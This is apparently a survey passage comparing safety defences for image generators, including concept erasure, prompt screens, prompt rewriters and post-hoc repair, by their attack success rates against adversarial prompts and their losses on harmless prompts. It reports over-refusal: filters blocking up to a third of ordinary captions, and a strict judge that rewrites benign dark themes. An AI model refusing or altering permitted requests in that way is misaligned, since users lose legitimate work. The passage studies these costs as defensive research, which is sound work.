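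A larger test uses written words that are actually offensive. Newer models can put legible text on signs and shirts, including slurs. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* introduced ToxicBench, which combines 218 prompt templates with 437 offensive words and measures how well a text-reading program recovers the requested word from the picture, using an F1 score over characters with a maximum of 100. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3 with three defences. AURA dampens neurons linked to toxic language, Safe-CLIP retrains the text encoder on pairs of safe and unsafe examples, and the benchmark's developers retrained the encoder to treat offensive words like harmless substitutes.

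| Defence | Harmless words, F1 | Offensive words, F1 | CLIP score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 92.6 to 93.0 | 91.7 |
| AURA | 57.7 | 55.7 | 91.5 |
| Safe-CLIP | 65.8 | 60.1 | 91.3 |
| Developers' own | 60.0 | 69.1 | 91.3 |

All three defences badly damaged the spelling of harmless words, while the CLIP score fell by no more than 0.4. With the developers' own defence, F1 fell by 30 points for harmless words and only 23.5 for offensive ones. Their conclusion that it reduces offensive text more than twice as much as harmless text is true by an edit-distance measure they designed, which rose by 2.05 for offensive words and 0.75 for harmless ones.

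## Tests of whether a safer model still follows detailed prompts

A prompt can specify many details besides spelling. A request for three brown dogs beside a wooden bench specifies a number, a colour, a material and a position, and a model can get all of these wrong and still draw an attractive picture of dogs. Yousaf and colleagues tested eight existing defences for Stable Diffusion 1.4 for such errors, using TIFA, which uses questions about each picture, and GenEval, which checks objects, colours and counts. They also attacked each model with four sets of adversarial prompts and the sexual prompts from I2P.

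### The case of DES

Their main example is DES (Distorting Embedding Space), a defence that seemed to have almost no safety tax. Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, retrained only the text encoder, so that unsafe prompts receive vectors like those of safe ones. For each unsafe training prompt, a program finds the safe prompt whose vector $s^*$ is least similar and sets the target

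$$t=s^*-\alpha\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}$$

where $n$ is the original encoder's vector for "nudity" and $\alpha$ sets how far the target moves away from it. Training pulls the vector of the unsafe prompt towards $t$, so an attack prompt may yield a painting of a fox. A second part of the loss keeps the vectors of safe prompts near their old positions, and a third moves the vector for "nudity" towards that of an empty prompt. Training takes 90 seconds, and the new encoder adds no time to generation.

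DES did well on the usual measures in the tests by Yousaf and colleagues. FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23, and the CLIP score fell only from 26.5 to 25.5. But TIFA fell 6.2%, from 76.3 to 71.6. Accuracy on questions about food fell from 84.1 to 71.1, while accuracy on spatial relations fell only from 52.9 to 51.7. The CLIP score was about 0.30 in every category, so it did not show where the model had got worse. Food has no obvious connection with nudity, whereas tests of concept erasure usually find damage to concepts closely related to the erased one.

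DES's overall drop of 4.7 points is too large to be chance. With one picture for each TIFA prompt, the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly 0.4 points if the answers about a picture are independent, and 0.9 points if they are all right or all wrong together.

### Losses across eight defences

The table lists the defences by their loss on TIFA. The last column gives the attack success rate averaged over the five sets of risky prompts. STEREO is the aggressive erasure method from the entanglement experiments, and SafeR-CLIP is a later variant of Safe-CLIP that moves unsafe prompts to nearby safe ones.

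| Defence | FID | CLIP score | TIFA | Loss on TIFA | Loss on GenEval | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | | | 67.6% |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 2.0% | 7.6% | 18.1% |
| SLD, medium | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 3.1% | 3.9% | 59.8% |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 6.2% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 8.4% | 23.2% | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 17.3% | 10.9% | 0.4% |
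| MACE | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 18.0% | 40.5% | 7.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 32.31 | 22.4 | 60.7 | 20.4% | 35.0% | 35.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 21.2% | 35.7% | 38.1% |

AdvUnlearn resisted attacks best but lost 17.3% on TIFA. RECE and SLD lost much less, but many more attacks on them succeeded. None of the eight methods had both a TIFA loss below 6% and an attack success rate below 18%. A large loss did not guarantee safety, since Safe-CLIP lost the most on TIFA and 38% of attacks on it still succeeded.

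All five defences that lost more than 8% on TIFA also had clearly worse FIDs and CLIP scores. These usual measures were misleading among the defences with smaller losses. DES lost twice as much on TIFA as SLD, even though the two had the same CLIP score and FID improved with DES but worsened with SLD.

The figures for Safe-CLIP may be too pessimistic. Ahn and Jung tested it on the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the base model had very similar scores, and found that FID rose by less than 1 point and the CLIP score fell by 0.7. In the later test, by Yousaf and colleagues, FID almost doubled and the CLIP score fell by 4.2. Yousaf and colleagues implemented Safe-CLIP as described in an earlier paper of their own, so the two teams may have tested quite different versions.

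### A second team's results

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 17 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested all 17 on T2I-CompBench++, which scores colours, shapes, textures, positions, counts and more complex combinations, and some on GenEval as well. They also took 200 nudity prompts from I2P and had a language model remove the nudity from each, for example by turning "a naked man" into "a man". These rewritten prompts test how the models handle harmless requests very close to the unsafe concept.

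| Method | Nudity removed | FID | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval | Harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17.87 | | | |
| SPM | 59% | 18.04 | +0.4% | +0.9% | −2.9% |
| UCE | 93.5% | 18.24 | +1.2% | −4.1% | −1.8% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 18.34 | 0.0% | +1.5% | −14.7% |
| ESD | 93% | 17.96 | −10.5% | −11.1% | −9.2% |
| MACE | 89.5% | 18.82 | −16.6% | −15.9% | −36.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 18.48 | −36.6% | −10.2% | −64.5% |
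| EraseDiff | 100% | 73.11 | −83.7% | −96.5% | −92.7% |

All the methods in the table except EraseDiff, which ruined the model, had FIDs within one point of the base model's. Their scores on T2I-CompBench++ ranged from slightly above the base model's to more than a third below it. This supports the claim that a model can get much worse at following prompts with little change in its FID.

The two teams' GenEval results agree closely for AdvUnlearn (10.2% and 10.9%) but not for MACE (15.9% and 40.5%). Yousaf and colleagues left out GenEval's position task, but removing it from the other team's scores would barely change that team's MACE figure. The teams may have used different versions of the edited model. The benchmark also matters, since AdvUnlearn's loss was more than three times as large on T2I-CompBench++ as on GenEval.

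Koma and colleagues conclude that effective removal consistently damages composition, with ACE as an exception. It removed nudity in 99.5% of cases with no loss on average on either benchmark. However, it lost 14.7% on the harmless rewrites, which suggests that it damages content close to nudity, which general benchmarks rarely test. The team did not test the methods against adversarial prompts. This matters because UCE, which removed nudity in 93.5% of cases in this study, has proved easy to attack elsewhere.

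### Semantic collapse

Yousaf and colleagues trace the TIFA losses of DES and similar methods to the vectors that the retrained text encoder gives to harmless prompts. They call the problem semantic collapse, and it has two parts. First, the vectors move closer together, which leaves the image network with less to distinguish one prompt from another. For $B$ prompts with vectors $z_i$ of length 1 and mean $\bar z$, the spread is

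$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert_2^2=1-\lVert\bar z\rVert_2^2$$

The second equality holds because every vector has length 1. If all prompts had the same vector, the spread would be zero. The average squared distance between two prompt vectors is proportional to $S$, so the ratio of the new spread to the old shows how much closer together the vectors have moved. The ratio was 0.80 for DES and about 0.71 for AdvUnlearn.

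The second part is a change in which prompts lie near each other. In the original encoder, the closest prompts to "three golden retrievers" might be "three dogs" and "two golden retrievers". After retraining, a prompt about a cat might be among them. For each prompt, let $N_0$ be its $K$ nearest neighbours in the original encoder and $N_\theta$ those in the retrained one. Their overlap is

$$J=\frac{|N_0\cap N_\theta|}{|N_0\cup N_\theta|}$$

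With $K=5$, a prompt that keeps four of its neighbours has an overlap of 0.67, and one that keeps three has 0.43. DES averaged 0.52.

DES has a loss term meant to keep the vectors of safe prompts in place, but it is computed for each prompt separately. If the vectors for "two dogs" and "three dogs" are 10 degrees apart and each moves 5 degrees towards the other, each still has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with its old position, so the penalty is tiny. But the two prompts now have the same vector, so the image network receives the same input for both and has no information about which number of dogs to draw.

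Across the eleven TIFA categories, accuracy under DES tended to drop more where the spread ratio was smaller (correlation −0.86) and where neighbour overlap was lower (−0.90). Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the largest drop in accuracy.

These correlations don't establish a cause. They rest on only eleven points, so an extreme case such as food can strongly affect them. More aggressive retraining in a category could also shrink the spread and reorder the neighbours while spoiling the pictures in some other way. Comparing methods raises further doubts, since DES and AdvUnlearn had almost the same neighbour overlap (0.52 and 0.50) but TIFA scores 8.5 points apart. STEREO and MACE leave the text encoder unchanged, so its vectors cannot have collapsed, yet they lost 8.4% and 18.0%. Semantic collapse can therefore explain, at most, the losses of defences that retrain the encoder.

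Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, found a related disturbance when they removed a set of directions associated with seven kinds of unsafe content from an unchanged text encoder's vectors. Harmless terms close to unsafe ones, such as those for medical emergencies and combat sports, lost more of their ten nearest neighbours than other harmless terms did. Removing more directions made this worse. The experiment measured only vectors, so it doesn't show whether these changes cause errors in the images.

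### SAGE, a repair for DES

A better test of cause is to prevent the collapse and see whether TIFA recovers. Yousaf and colleagues did this with SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization), which adds two penalties to the training of DES. The first applies only when the spread falls below that of the original encoder:

$$L_{\text{spread}}=\max(0,\;S_0-S_\theta)$$

The second penalty protects neighbours. For each safe prompt, a program finds the 15 most similar prompts in the original encoder. It then compares the cosine similarities of these pairs before and after retraining:

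$$L_{\text{neighbour}}=1-\text{corr}\big(\cos_0(i,j),\,\cos_\theta(i,j)\big)$$

The penalty is zero when the new similarities rise and fall exactly with the old ones. The plain version of the penalty also restored some of the original encoder's unsafe associations, and the average attack success rate reached 4.3%. The researchers therefore add the vector for "nudity" to the retrained vectors before computing their similarities, which lowered the rate to 1.1% in the same test.

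The next table shows what each penalty contributes.

| Training | FID | TIFA | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.23 | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| DES | 16.23 | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| DES with spread penalty | 15.74 | 74.5 | 1.1% |
| DES with neighbour penalty | 15.99 | 76.0 | 1.7% |
| DES with both (SAGE) | 15.93 | 75.4 | 1.2% |

The spread penalty alone recovered 2.9 of the 4.7 points that DES had lost, and the neighbour penalty alone recovered 4.4. This is much stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the accuracy changed with it. Using both penalties gave no better TIFA score than the neighbour penalty alone, although a difference of 0.6 points could be chance. An alternative explanation is that each penalty also discourages changes to the encoder in general. The researchers report no run in which they only gave more weight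 to DES's existing protection for safe prompts, which might also have recovered some of the loss.

With both penalties, the model's score fell by 1.2% on TIFA and 1.6% on GenEval, and attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on average. The score on food questions recovered to 83.5, close to the base model's 84.1. The remaining TIFA loss of 0.9 points is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The reported attack success rate is probably a little too low. The researchers chose 15 neighbours after trying seven values on prompts from the same attack sets. The other values gave average rates from 1.4% to 4.1% with no clear trend, so 15 may have done best partly by luck. They also used one random seed throughout, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a model can pass a safety test with one seed and fail with another. Even 4.1% would be well below the rate for most of the earlier defences.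 In a separate test, an attack that optimises its prompts against the text encoder succeeded at most 2.3% of the time, compared with at least 84.5% against the base model.

SAGE is a built-in defence, so its results count against the view that only external methods can avoid the safety tax. They also count against the stronger claim by Meng and colleagues that removing harmful concepts inevitably damages harmless ones. SAGE's results are still consistent with the theory of entanglement, because no TIFA category focuses on swimwear, medical images or classical nudes, and SAGE has not been tested on harmless rewrites like those that exposed ACE's losses.

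### Longer prompts, wider policies and newer models

SAGE did less well in harder tests. On 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words, GPT-4o scored the base model's pictures 56.1, SAGE's 53.0 and DES's 44.5. SAGE lost 5.5%, more than four times its loss on TIFA. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE's TIFA score was 75.7, 4.3% below the base model's 79.1, and 12.2% of attacks succeeded. AlignGuard lost about as much on that model, but 36.5% of attacks succeeded against it.

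A wider safety policy may also increase the tax. Most of these experiments concern sexual content. When Yousaf and colleagues trained SAGE to suppress violence, hate and other categories too, its CLIP score fell to 24.9, from 26.5 for the base model. The version that targeted only nudity lost 0.1. When Ahn and Jung targeted nudity with DES, FID improved from the base model's 16.57 to 15.44, but it worsened to 19.10 when they targeted the wider set. Neither team reports TIFA for the wider versions, so it is unclear whether SAGE still comes close to avoiding the tax when it targets more categories.

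Evidence from newer architectures is thin. *SafeRoPE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DES on FLUX.1-dev and used another model to score how well the images matched 1,000 COCO captions. The score was 87.4 with DES and 87.5 without. The unsafe rate on I2P also barely changed, from 10.3% to 10.1%, so DES may have avoided a safety tax because it had little effect on the model. Ahn and Jung had reported a large effect on FLUX.1, with average attack success falling from 56.4% to 8.9%. The attacks they used differ from ordinary I2P prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement. None of these tests covers Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage or Z-Image, which *InGuard* (2026) lists among today's open models.

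### Defences that leave the weights unchanged

Few researchers have used TIFA to test defences that leave the base model's weights unchanged. The closest case is *SAFREE* (2024), which finds risky words in the encoded prompt and removes the part of their vectors that points towards unsafe concepts. It relies on the model's own text encoder, so it is at best a borderline example of external rectification. On 1,000 COCO samples, it lowered the TIFA score by 1.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.1% for SDXL and 1.4% for Stable Diffusion 3.

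That is similar to SAGE's loss on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although the two studies used different prompts. The methods differed much more in safety. Yousaf and colleagues report that, on four sets of adversarial prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, attacks succeeded 44.3% of the time against SAFREE and 0.9% against SAGE. Leaving the model's weights unchanged, as SAFREE does, therefore gave no clear advantage in these tests.

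The same safety comparison includes several external prompt filters. Two of them, OpenAI's moderation service and GuardT2I, missed 30.3% and 5.9% of the attacks, respectively. The researchers did not run these filters on the TIFA prompts, so the study does not show how many harmless requests they would block. It also includes no external module that corrects a picture during or after generation.

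Newer work on training-free defences still relies mainly on the older measures. Park and colleagues used FID and a CLIP score to measure their method's effect on harmless images, and both stayed close to the base model's. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports that adding its method to SAFREE improved FID from 23.73 to 20.95 and left the CLIP score at 30.36. DES also improved FID, but lost 13 points on questions about food.

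## Experiments on screening and rewriting prompts

A defence that acts only on the prompt does not change the generator, so it can harm a benign request only by refusing it or changing its meaning. Existing methods differ widely in how often they do this and how much harm results.

### Three ways to act on a prompt

A screen reads the prompt and blocks it if it looks risky. The simplest screens search for forbidden words, which users can avoid by paraphrasing. *Latent Guard* (2024) looks for unsafe concepts instead. It uses prompts written by a language model to train a small network on top of the generator's text encoder by contrastive learning. This pulls the vectors of matching items together and pushes the others apart. *GuardT2I* (2024) targets adversarial prompts, which may read as gibberish but produce vectors close to those of an unsafe request. It translates the encoder's vectors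 back into plain text and screens that text.

A rewriter changes the prompt's wording and lets generation go ahead. POSI (2024) is a Llama 7B language model fine-tuned to turn unsafe prompts into safer ones. Its code is not public, so figures that other teams report for it may describe a reconstruction. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini in its place, with instructions to return harmless prompts exactly as written and never to add details or shorten the text.

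VALOR, from 2026, decides whether to rewrite before it does so. Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, gave it three tests for risk. The first looks for blocked words, and the second measures how similar the prompt is to a set of unsafe phrases. The third looks for combinations that are offensive only together, such as pole dancing in a parliament. If $f$ turns a text into a vector, the third test flags a prompt $p$ when

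$$\max_{\ell}\cos(f(p),f(\ell))>\tau_v\quad\text{and}\quad\max_{a}\cos(f(p),f(a))>\tau_v$$

where $\ell$ runs over a list of sensitive places and $a$ over a list of inappropriate acts. A separate grammatical check catches prompts such as "naked running is forbidden", because an image generator tends to draw the running and ignore the ban. A language model then rewrites the flagged prompts. If the picture still fails a safety check, VALOR adds a phrase asking for an artistic illustration style and generates it again.

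*PromptGuard* (2025) adds the same learned vector to every prompt without changing the prompt's words. The paper compares this "safety pseudoword" to the hidden instructions that chatbots receive before each conversation. The method needs no additional model when it runs, and the paper reports that it is 3.8 times as efficient as earlier moderation methods. However, the softmax in the cross-attention formula divides a fixed total weight among the prompt's vectors, so the extra vector takes some weight from the others at every location of every picture, including harmless ones.

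### Prompt projection step by step

The total-variation theorem requires change only on risky prompts. Lee and colleagues designed SPOT (Selective Prompt Projection) to come close to that ideal. Ideally, the method would replace each risky prompt with the nearest prompt whose pictures are safe enough. Nobody can compute this exactly, because a prompt's true risk is an average over all the pictures it could produce. SPOT approximates it with a language model that judges prompts and a vision-language model that judges finished pictures. It works as follows:

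1. The language model proposes several edited versions of the prompt, replacing only the risky phrases.
2. It scores the original and each edit for risk, from 0 to 1.
3. A program chooses the version with the lowest value of the objective below. If that version is still too risky, the search continues from it for a limited number of rounds.
4. The unchanged generator draws a picture from the chosen prompt.
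5. The vision-language model scores the picture. If the score is at or below the threshold $\tau$, the user receives the picture. Otherwise, the process starts again from the original prompt, up to a maximum number of attempts.

For an original prompt $c$ and a candidate $c'$, the objective is

$$J(c')=d(c,c')+\alpha\,\max(0,\;\hat u(c')-\tau)$$

The first term is the angle between the two prompts' vectors, which come from a separate model that encodes sentences:

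$$d(c,c')=\arccos\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(c')}{\lVert\phi(c)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(c')\rVert}$$

The second term penalises risk above the threshold. To estimate the risk $\hat u$, the program prompts the language model to answer "A" for safe or "B" for unsafe and computes $p_B/(p_A+p_B)$ from the probabilities of the two answers. The vision-language model scores pictures the same way.

The following example uses $\tau=0.05$ and $\alpha=20$, with invented distances and risks.

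| Candidate | Distance $d$ | Risk $\hat u$ | Objective $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wounded knight lying on a battlefield at sunset (original) | 0 | 0.60 | 11.00 |
| A knight lying on a battlefield at sunset | 0.25 | 0.12 | 1.65 |
| A knight resting in a meadow at sunset | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| A bowl of fruit on a table | 1.45 | 0.01 | 1.45 |

The program chooses the meadow. If the knight in the picture still looks injured, the vision-language model might score it at 0.20. SPOT would then discard the picture and propose new edits, perhaps a knight having a picnic. SPOT leaves a prompt such as "a dog catching a frisbee" unchanged. The prompt's distance from itself is zero, and its penalty is also zero as long as its risk is below 0.05, so no edit can have a lower value of $J$.

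The bowl of fruit scores better than the second candidate, although the second is much closer to the request. With these settings, the objective penalizes an excess risk of 0.08 about as much as turning the sentence's vector through a right angle. The result therefore stays close to the request mainly because of the instruction to propose small edits, and the objective contributes less to this than its first term suggests.

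SPOT never refuses a request. If every attempt fails, it returns the last picture even though the judge rejected it. This happened for 3.6% of prompts in the efficiency tests, where SPOT needed 1.78 attempts on average.

### The comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Lee and colleagues compared SPOT with thirteen other systems, including the undefended model. They measured safety with Q16 and NudeNet together, and usefulness on 3,000 COCO captions. The table shows the results most relevant to prompts, along with those for three built-in defences. IPR, from 2025, rewrites a prompt repeatedly and checks an image each time.

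| Defence | How it acts | Unsafe rate on I2P | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 36% | 33.42 | 32.34 |
| SLD | Steers sampling | 19% | 32.21 | 36.29 |
| ESD-u | Edits weights | 25% | 27.21 | 34.41 |
| AlignGuard | Adds trained weights | 11% | 32.27 | 38.82 |
| Latent Guard | Blocks prompts | 16% | 33.26 | 33.59 |
| GuardT2I | Blocks prompts | 9% | 33.20 | 38.71 |
| POSI | Rewrites prompts | 15% | 28.49 | 34.26 |
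| VALOR | Rewrites prompts | 18% | 33.28 | 32.61 |
| IPR | Rewrites prompts | 8% | 30.10 | 37.78 |
| PromptGuard | Adds a vector | 12% | 27.70 | 46.39 |
| SPOT | Rewrites prompts | 6% | 33.36 | 32.46 |

SPOT had the lowest unsafe rate, 6%, and almost the same CLIP score and FID as the base model. That rate may be as low as these detectors can register, given their false alarms. SPOT's loss of 0.06 in CLIP score is too small to interpret, because swapping the meanings of "A" and "B" in the two judges' instructions changed the score by 0.11. The results were similar on the larger SDXL, where the unsafe rate fell from 31% to 4% and the CLIP score from 36.05 to 36.01.

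POSI and PromptGuard also leave the model's weights unchanged, but they scored about four points lower on CLIP than SLD, which steers every generation, and well below AlignGuard, which retrains the model. Keeping the model frozen therefore doesn't by itself avoid a safety tax.

Lee and colleagues may have taken the rows for the built-in defences from the AlignGuard paper instead of running new tests, since the unsafe rates on I2P match to the percentage point. This wouldn't affect the comparison among the methods that act on prompts.

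Zhao and colleagues also tested VALOR on COCO, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP score was 24.65 both with and without it, and FID improved from 17.04 to 15.89. (Their text gives 27.69 as the CLIP score on benign images, but their table lists that figure for sexual prompts from I2P.) VALOR should leave nearly all COCO captions unchanged, so rewriting is unlikely to have improved the FID. Differences in random noise between the two sets of images are a more plausible cause.

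### Refusals that image scores leave out

In the table, the CLIP scores for the two screens, Latent Guard and GuardT2I, are within about 0.2 of the base model's. These scores cover only the prompts the screens let through, since a blocked prompt produces no picture. Lee and colleagues counted the refusals separately and found that Latent Guard blocked 13.53% of the 3,000 harmless COCO captions and GuardT2I blocked 32.87%.

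The effect on the average would be large if refusals counted. Suppose each refusal received a CLIP score of zero. The averages would then be

$$0.8647\times33.26=28.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.6713\times33.20=22.3$$

for Latent Guard and GuardT2I, respectively. The first is close to POSI's score and the second is lower than any in the table. A black picture would score somewhat above zero, so these figures exaggerate the fall.

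FID reflects some of this loss indirectly. If a screen blocks some subjects more often than others, the remaining pictures are no longer a representative sample of COCO, and their FID can rise even though each picture is identical to what the base model would have generated. GuardT2I's FID of 38.71 therefore doesn't show that the screen damaged the pictures.

The refusal rates apply to one setting of each filter. A more permissive threshold would block fewer harmless captions but let more unsafe prompts through. If Yousaf and colleagues used a similar setting when GuardT2I missed only 5.9% of their attacks, the filter would also have blocked about a third of ordinary requests.

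### How often rewriters change harmless prompts

In the same test, Lee and colleagues measured how selective each rewriter is by counting the COCO captions it returned unchanged. Any systematic loss must come from the changed captions, so dividing the fall in CLIP score by their share of all captions gives a rough estimate of the loss per rewrite.

| Rewriter | Captions unchanged | Fall in average CLIP score | Fall per changed caption |
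|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT | 97.70% | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| VALOR | 92.4% | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| IPR | 54.9% | 3.32 | 7.4 |
| POSI | 25.90% | 4.93 | 6.7 |

POSI rewrote nearly three quarters of the harmless captions, and its rewrites moved the pictures far from the original requests. IPR changed fewer captions but did at least as much damage per changed caption. SPOT and VALOR changed few captions and did little damage to each, but their average losses are close to noise, so these per-caption estimates are very uncertain.

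Zhao and colleagues measured the value of selecting which prompts to rewrite by running VALOR without its risk tests, so that it rewrote every prompt. On 412 prompts about social norms, this version changed all the harmless ones, while the version with the tests changed only 6.5% of them. The share of safe pictures was nearly the same, at 97.3% without the tests and 96.8% with them. Most of the unnecessary rewriting therefore added almost no safety. The set contains only about 153 harmless prompts, so 6.5% is about ten of them. The paper's main results list a rate of 0%, however, for what appears to be the same combination of models.

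Lee and colleagues did not test SPOT with TIFA, but SPOT leaves so many prompts unchanged that its TIFA score could not fall far. Even if SPOT ruined every caption it changed, the average TIFA score over similar captions would fall by only 2% or 3%. POSI's score could fall much further because POSI changes almost every prompt.

### Dependence on the judging model

This reassuring limit applies only to prompts that resemble COCO captions, which are a very easy test of whether SPOT leaves harmless prompts alone. This is because SPOT instructs its vision-language model to accept only pictures fit for a children's picture book or a "COCO-style dataset safe for toddlers". The model must treat a picture as unsafe if it contains fear, anger, conflict or a dark atmosphere, or if the model is not completely sure about it.

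The instructions to the rewriting model are just as strict. The new prompt must describe "a bright, cheerful, colorful, and relaxed scene suitable even for very young children", even if the user chose a different atmosphere. Ghosts and haunted settings must also be replaced. Most policies would allow a Halloween poster, a funeral in the rain or a ship in a storm, but SPOT would probably rewrite all three. Its safety tax on such requests could be large, and tests on COCO can't detect it.

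In a diagnostic test, Lee and colleagues had the judge score pictures for 1,000 unsafe prompts that had not been rewritten, and it accepted only 4.4%. Q16 and NudeNet flag about half of the base model's pictures for prompts from the same collection, so the judge seems to reject at least nine in ten of the pictures that these detectors would pass. Some of those pictures may be unsafe, but part of SPOT's advantage in the comparison must come from applying a much stricter policy than the one used for scoring.

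An operator can relax the policy by raising the threshold $\tau$, which is an advantage over methods that need retraining for each change of policy. On the AlignGuard test prompts, the unsafe rate rose steadily as $\tau$ went from 0.05 to 0.5. Raising $\tau$ would not change the strict wording of the instructions, however.

Results also depend on the size of the language model. With Qwen2.5 models, SPOT's unsafe rate on I2P was 14% at 0.5 billion parameters and 4% at 7 billion. On prompts that a generator is likely to misread, VALOR's detection step missed 33.3% of the cases it should have caught with a 1.8-billion-parameter model and 3.9% with a 7-billion-parameter model. Lee and colleagues warn that errors may still fall unequally on different groups of people, which these averages would not show.

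### DiSCO and repair after an unsafe picture

Another way to spare harmless prompts is to intervene only after the system has produced an unsafe image. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) first generates an image from the original prompt and runs a detector on it. If the detector finds nothing unsafe, the user receives that image. Otherwise, DiSCO searches for words that make the next image safer when added to the end of the prompt. It needs access only to the generated images, not to the generator's weights or internal activations.

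The search needs examples. For each system, people label 25 safe and 25 unsafe pictures that it generated from I2P prompts. The language model Llama 3 8B proposes additional word fragments, and the system draws a quick trial picture $\hat x$ for each proposal. CLIP converts the pictures into vectors, and DiSCO scores each proposal by

$$J=(1-\lambda)\,\overline{\cos}(\hat x,\text{safe examples})-\lambda\,\overline{\cos}(\hat x,\text{unsafe examples})$$

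where each bar denotes an average over eight examples drawn at random and $\lambda=0.5$. DiSCO keeps the four best candidates, extends each in four ways and repeats until the suffix is twelve fragments long. The first round has four trials and each of the other eleven has sixteen, which makes 180 trial pictures in all. For one prompt about a statue in the snow, for example, the suffix included "winter, snowy landscape".

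DiSCO reduced the average attack success rate from 32.9% to 18.8% across eight systems and four sets of adversarial prompts. The systems were four undefended models, including Flux, and four defended versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| System | Attack success before | Attack success with DiSCO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.1% | 46.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42.7% | 28.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 18.9% | 9.8% |
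| Flux | 40.7% | 22.1% |
| SLD, maximum | 40.7% | 23.0% |
| SAFREE | 28.3% | 12.6% |
| RECE | 12.7% | 4.0% |
| ESD | 11.7% | 4.8% |

DiSCO removed a larger share of the unsafe pictures from systems with a built-in defence than from systems without one. But combining DiSCO with a built-in defence keeps that defence's safety tax. RECE, one such defence, lowered the CLIP score on COCO from 26.5 to 25.7 on its own.

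NudeNet both decides when to start the search and measures the result, so the remaining 18.8% counted as successful attacks are all pictures that NudeNet flags. A system that withheld every flagged picture would therefore have a measured attack success rate of zero. Compared with such a filter, DiSCO adds a usable picture in roughly four out of ten cases where the filter would return none. A sensible operator would still run NudeNet on the final picture and block any that it flags. Pictures that NudeNet misses get through in either case.

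Much of the improvement also came without the search. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 340 prompts whose first picture was unsafe, adding an ordinary suffix from the language model left 73.2% unsafe, while DiSCO's search left 63.1%. Simply changing the prompt thus accounted for about 27 percentage points of the reduction, and the search, with its 180 trial pictures, for another ten.

To measure side effects, Zhang and colleagues applied DiSCO to 100 COCO captions, whether or not their pictures were unsafe. The CLIP score fell by an average of 4.7% for undefended models and 5.6% for defended ones. In normal use, DiSCO would affect harmless requests only after a false alarm. The loss on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 1.4 points per caption, so if the detector wrongly flagged 6% of harmless pictures, the average loss would be less than 0.1 points.

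### Delay and computation

False alarms have a higher price in time. A flagged prompt took DiSCO between 72 and 140 seconds, depending on the system and the hardware, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 needs 2.77 seconds for an ordinary picture. The average wait is

$$t=t_{\text{base}}+\rho\,t_{\text{search}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of prompts that DiSCO has to correct. At $\rho=1\%$, the average on Stable Diffusion 1.4 rises to 3.5 seconds. At 6%, it reaches 7.1 seconds, more than twice the original, although most users notice no delay at all and a few wait over a minute.

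These times assume that DiSCO can get rough trial pictures made in four denoising steps. In one test, using 50 steps per trial increased the search time from 61 seconds to 411. DiSCO needs no access to a model's internals, but on a commercial service that offers only full-quality pictures, users would wait a long time and have to pay for 180 pictures per correction.

Rewriting prompts before generation is much faster. VALOR added between 0.575 and 2.54 seconds per prompt, depending on the language model and the generator. The longest delay more than doubled the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 1.8 to 4.3 seconds. A similar delay adds relatively little to the time for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which took 35.5 seconds per picture in these tests.

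Lee and colleagues report that SPOT takes an average of only 0.38 seconds per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including the check of the picture. Zhao and colleagues needed far longer for a single picture from the nearly identical version 1.4 with no defence, so the two teams must have used different hardware or measured different things. In the SPOT experiments, a version that had the vision-language model check a picture for every candidate took 1.93 seconds, about five times as long as SPOT itself. Judging prompts first saves time because it picks out the candidates most likely to pass. Among the 1,000 unsafe prompts in the diagnostic test, the 1% with the lowest risk scores (only ten prompts) produced acceptable pictures 90% of the time, compared with 4.4% overall.

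All the rewriters also need memory for at least one more model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about one billion parameters, so a language model with 7 or 8 billion is much larger than the generator itself. Screens and PromptGuard take less compute to run, which is one reason an operator might accept their higher tax in refusals or quality.

### Requests whose meaning cannot survive the edit

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that when the unsafe content is inseparable from the core of a request, keeping the meaning may conflict with meeting the safety threshold. In one of their examples, SPOT turned a garbled adversarial prompt with words about racism and brutality into a sunny street mural of a happy, diverse community, which is safe but has almost nothing to do with the request.

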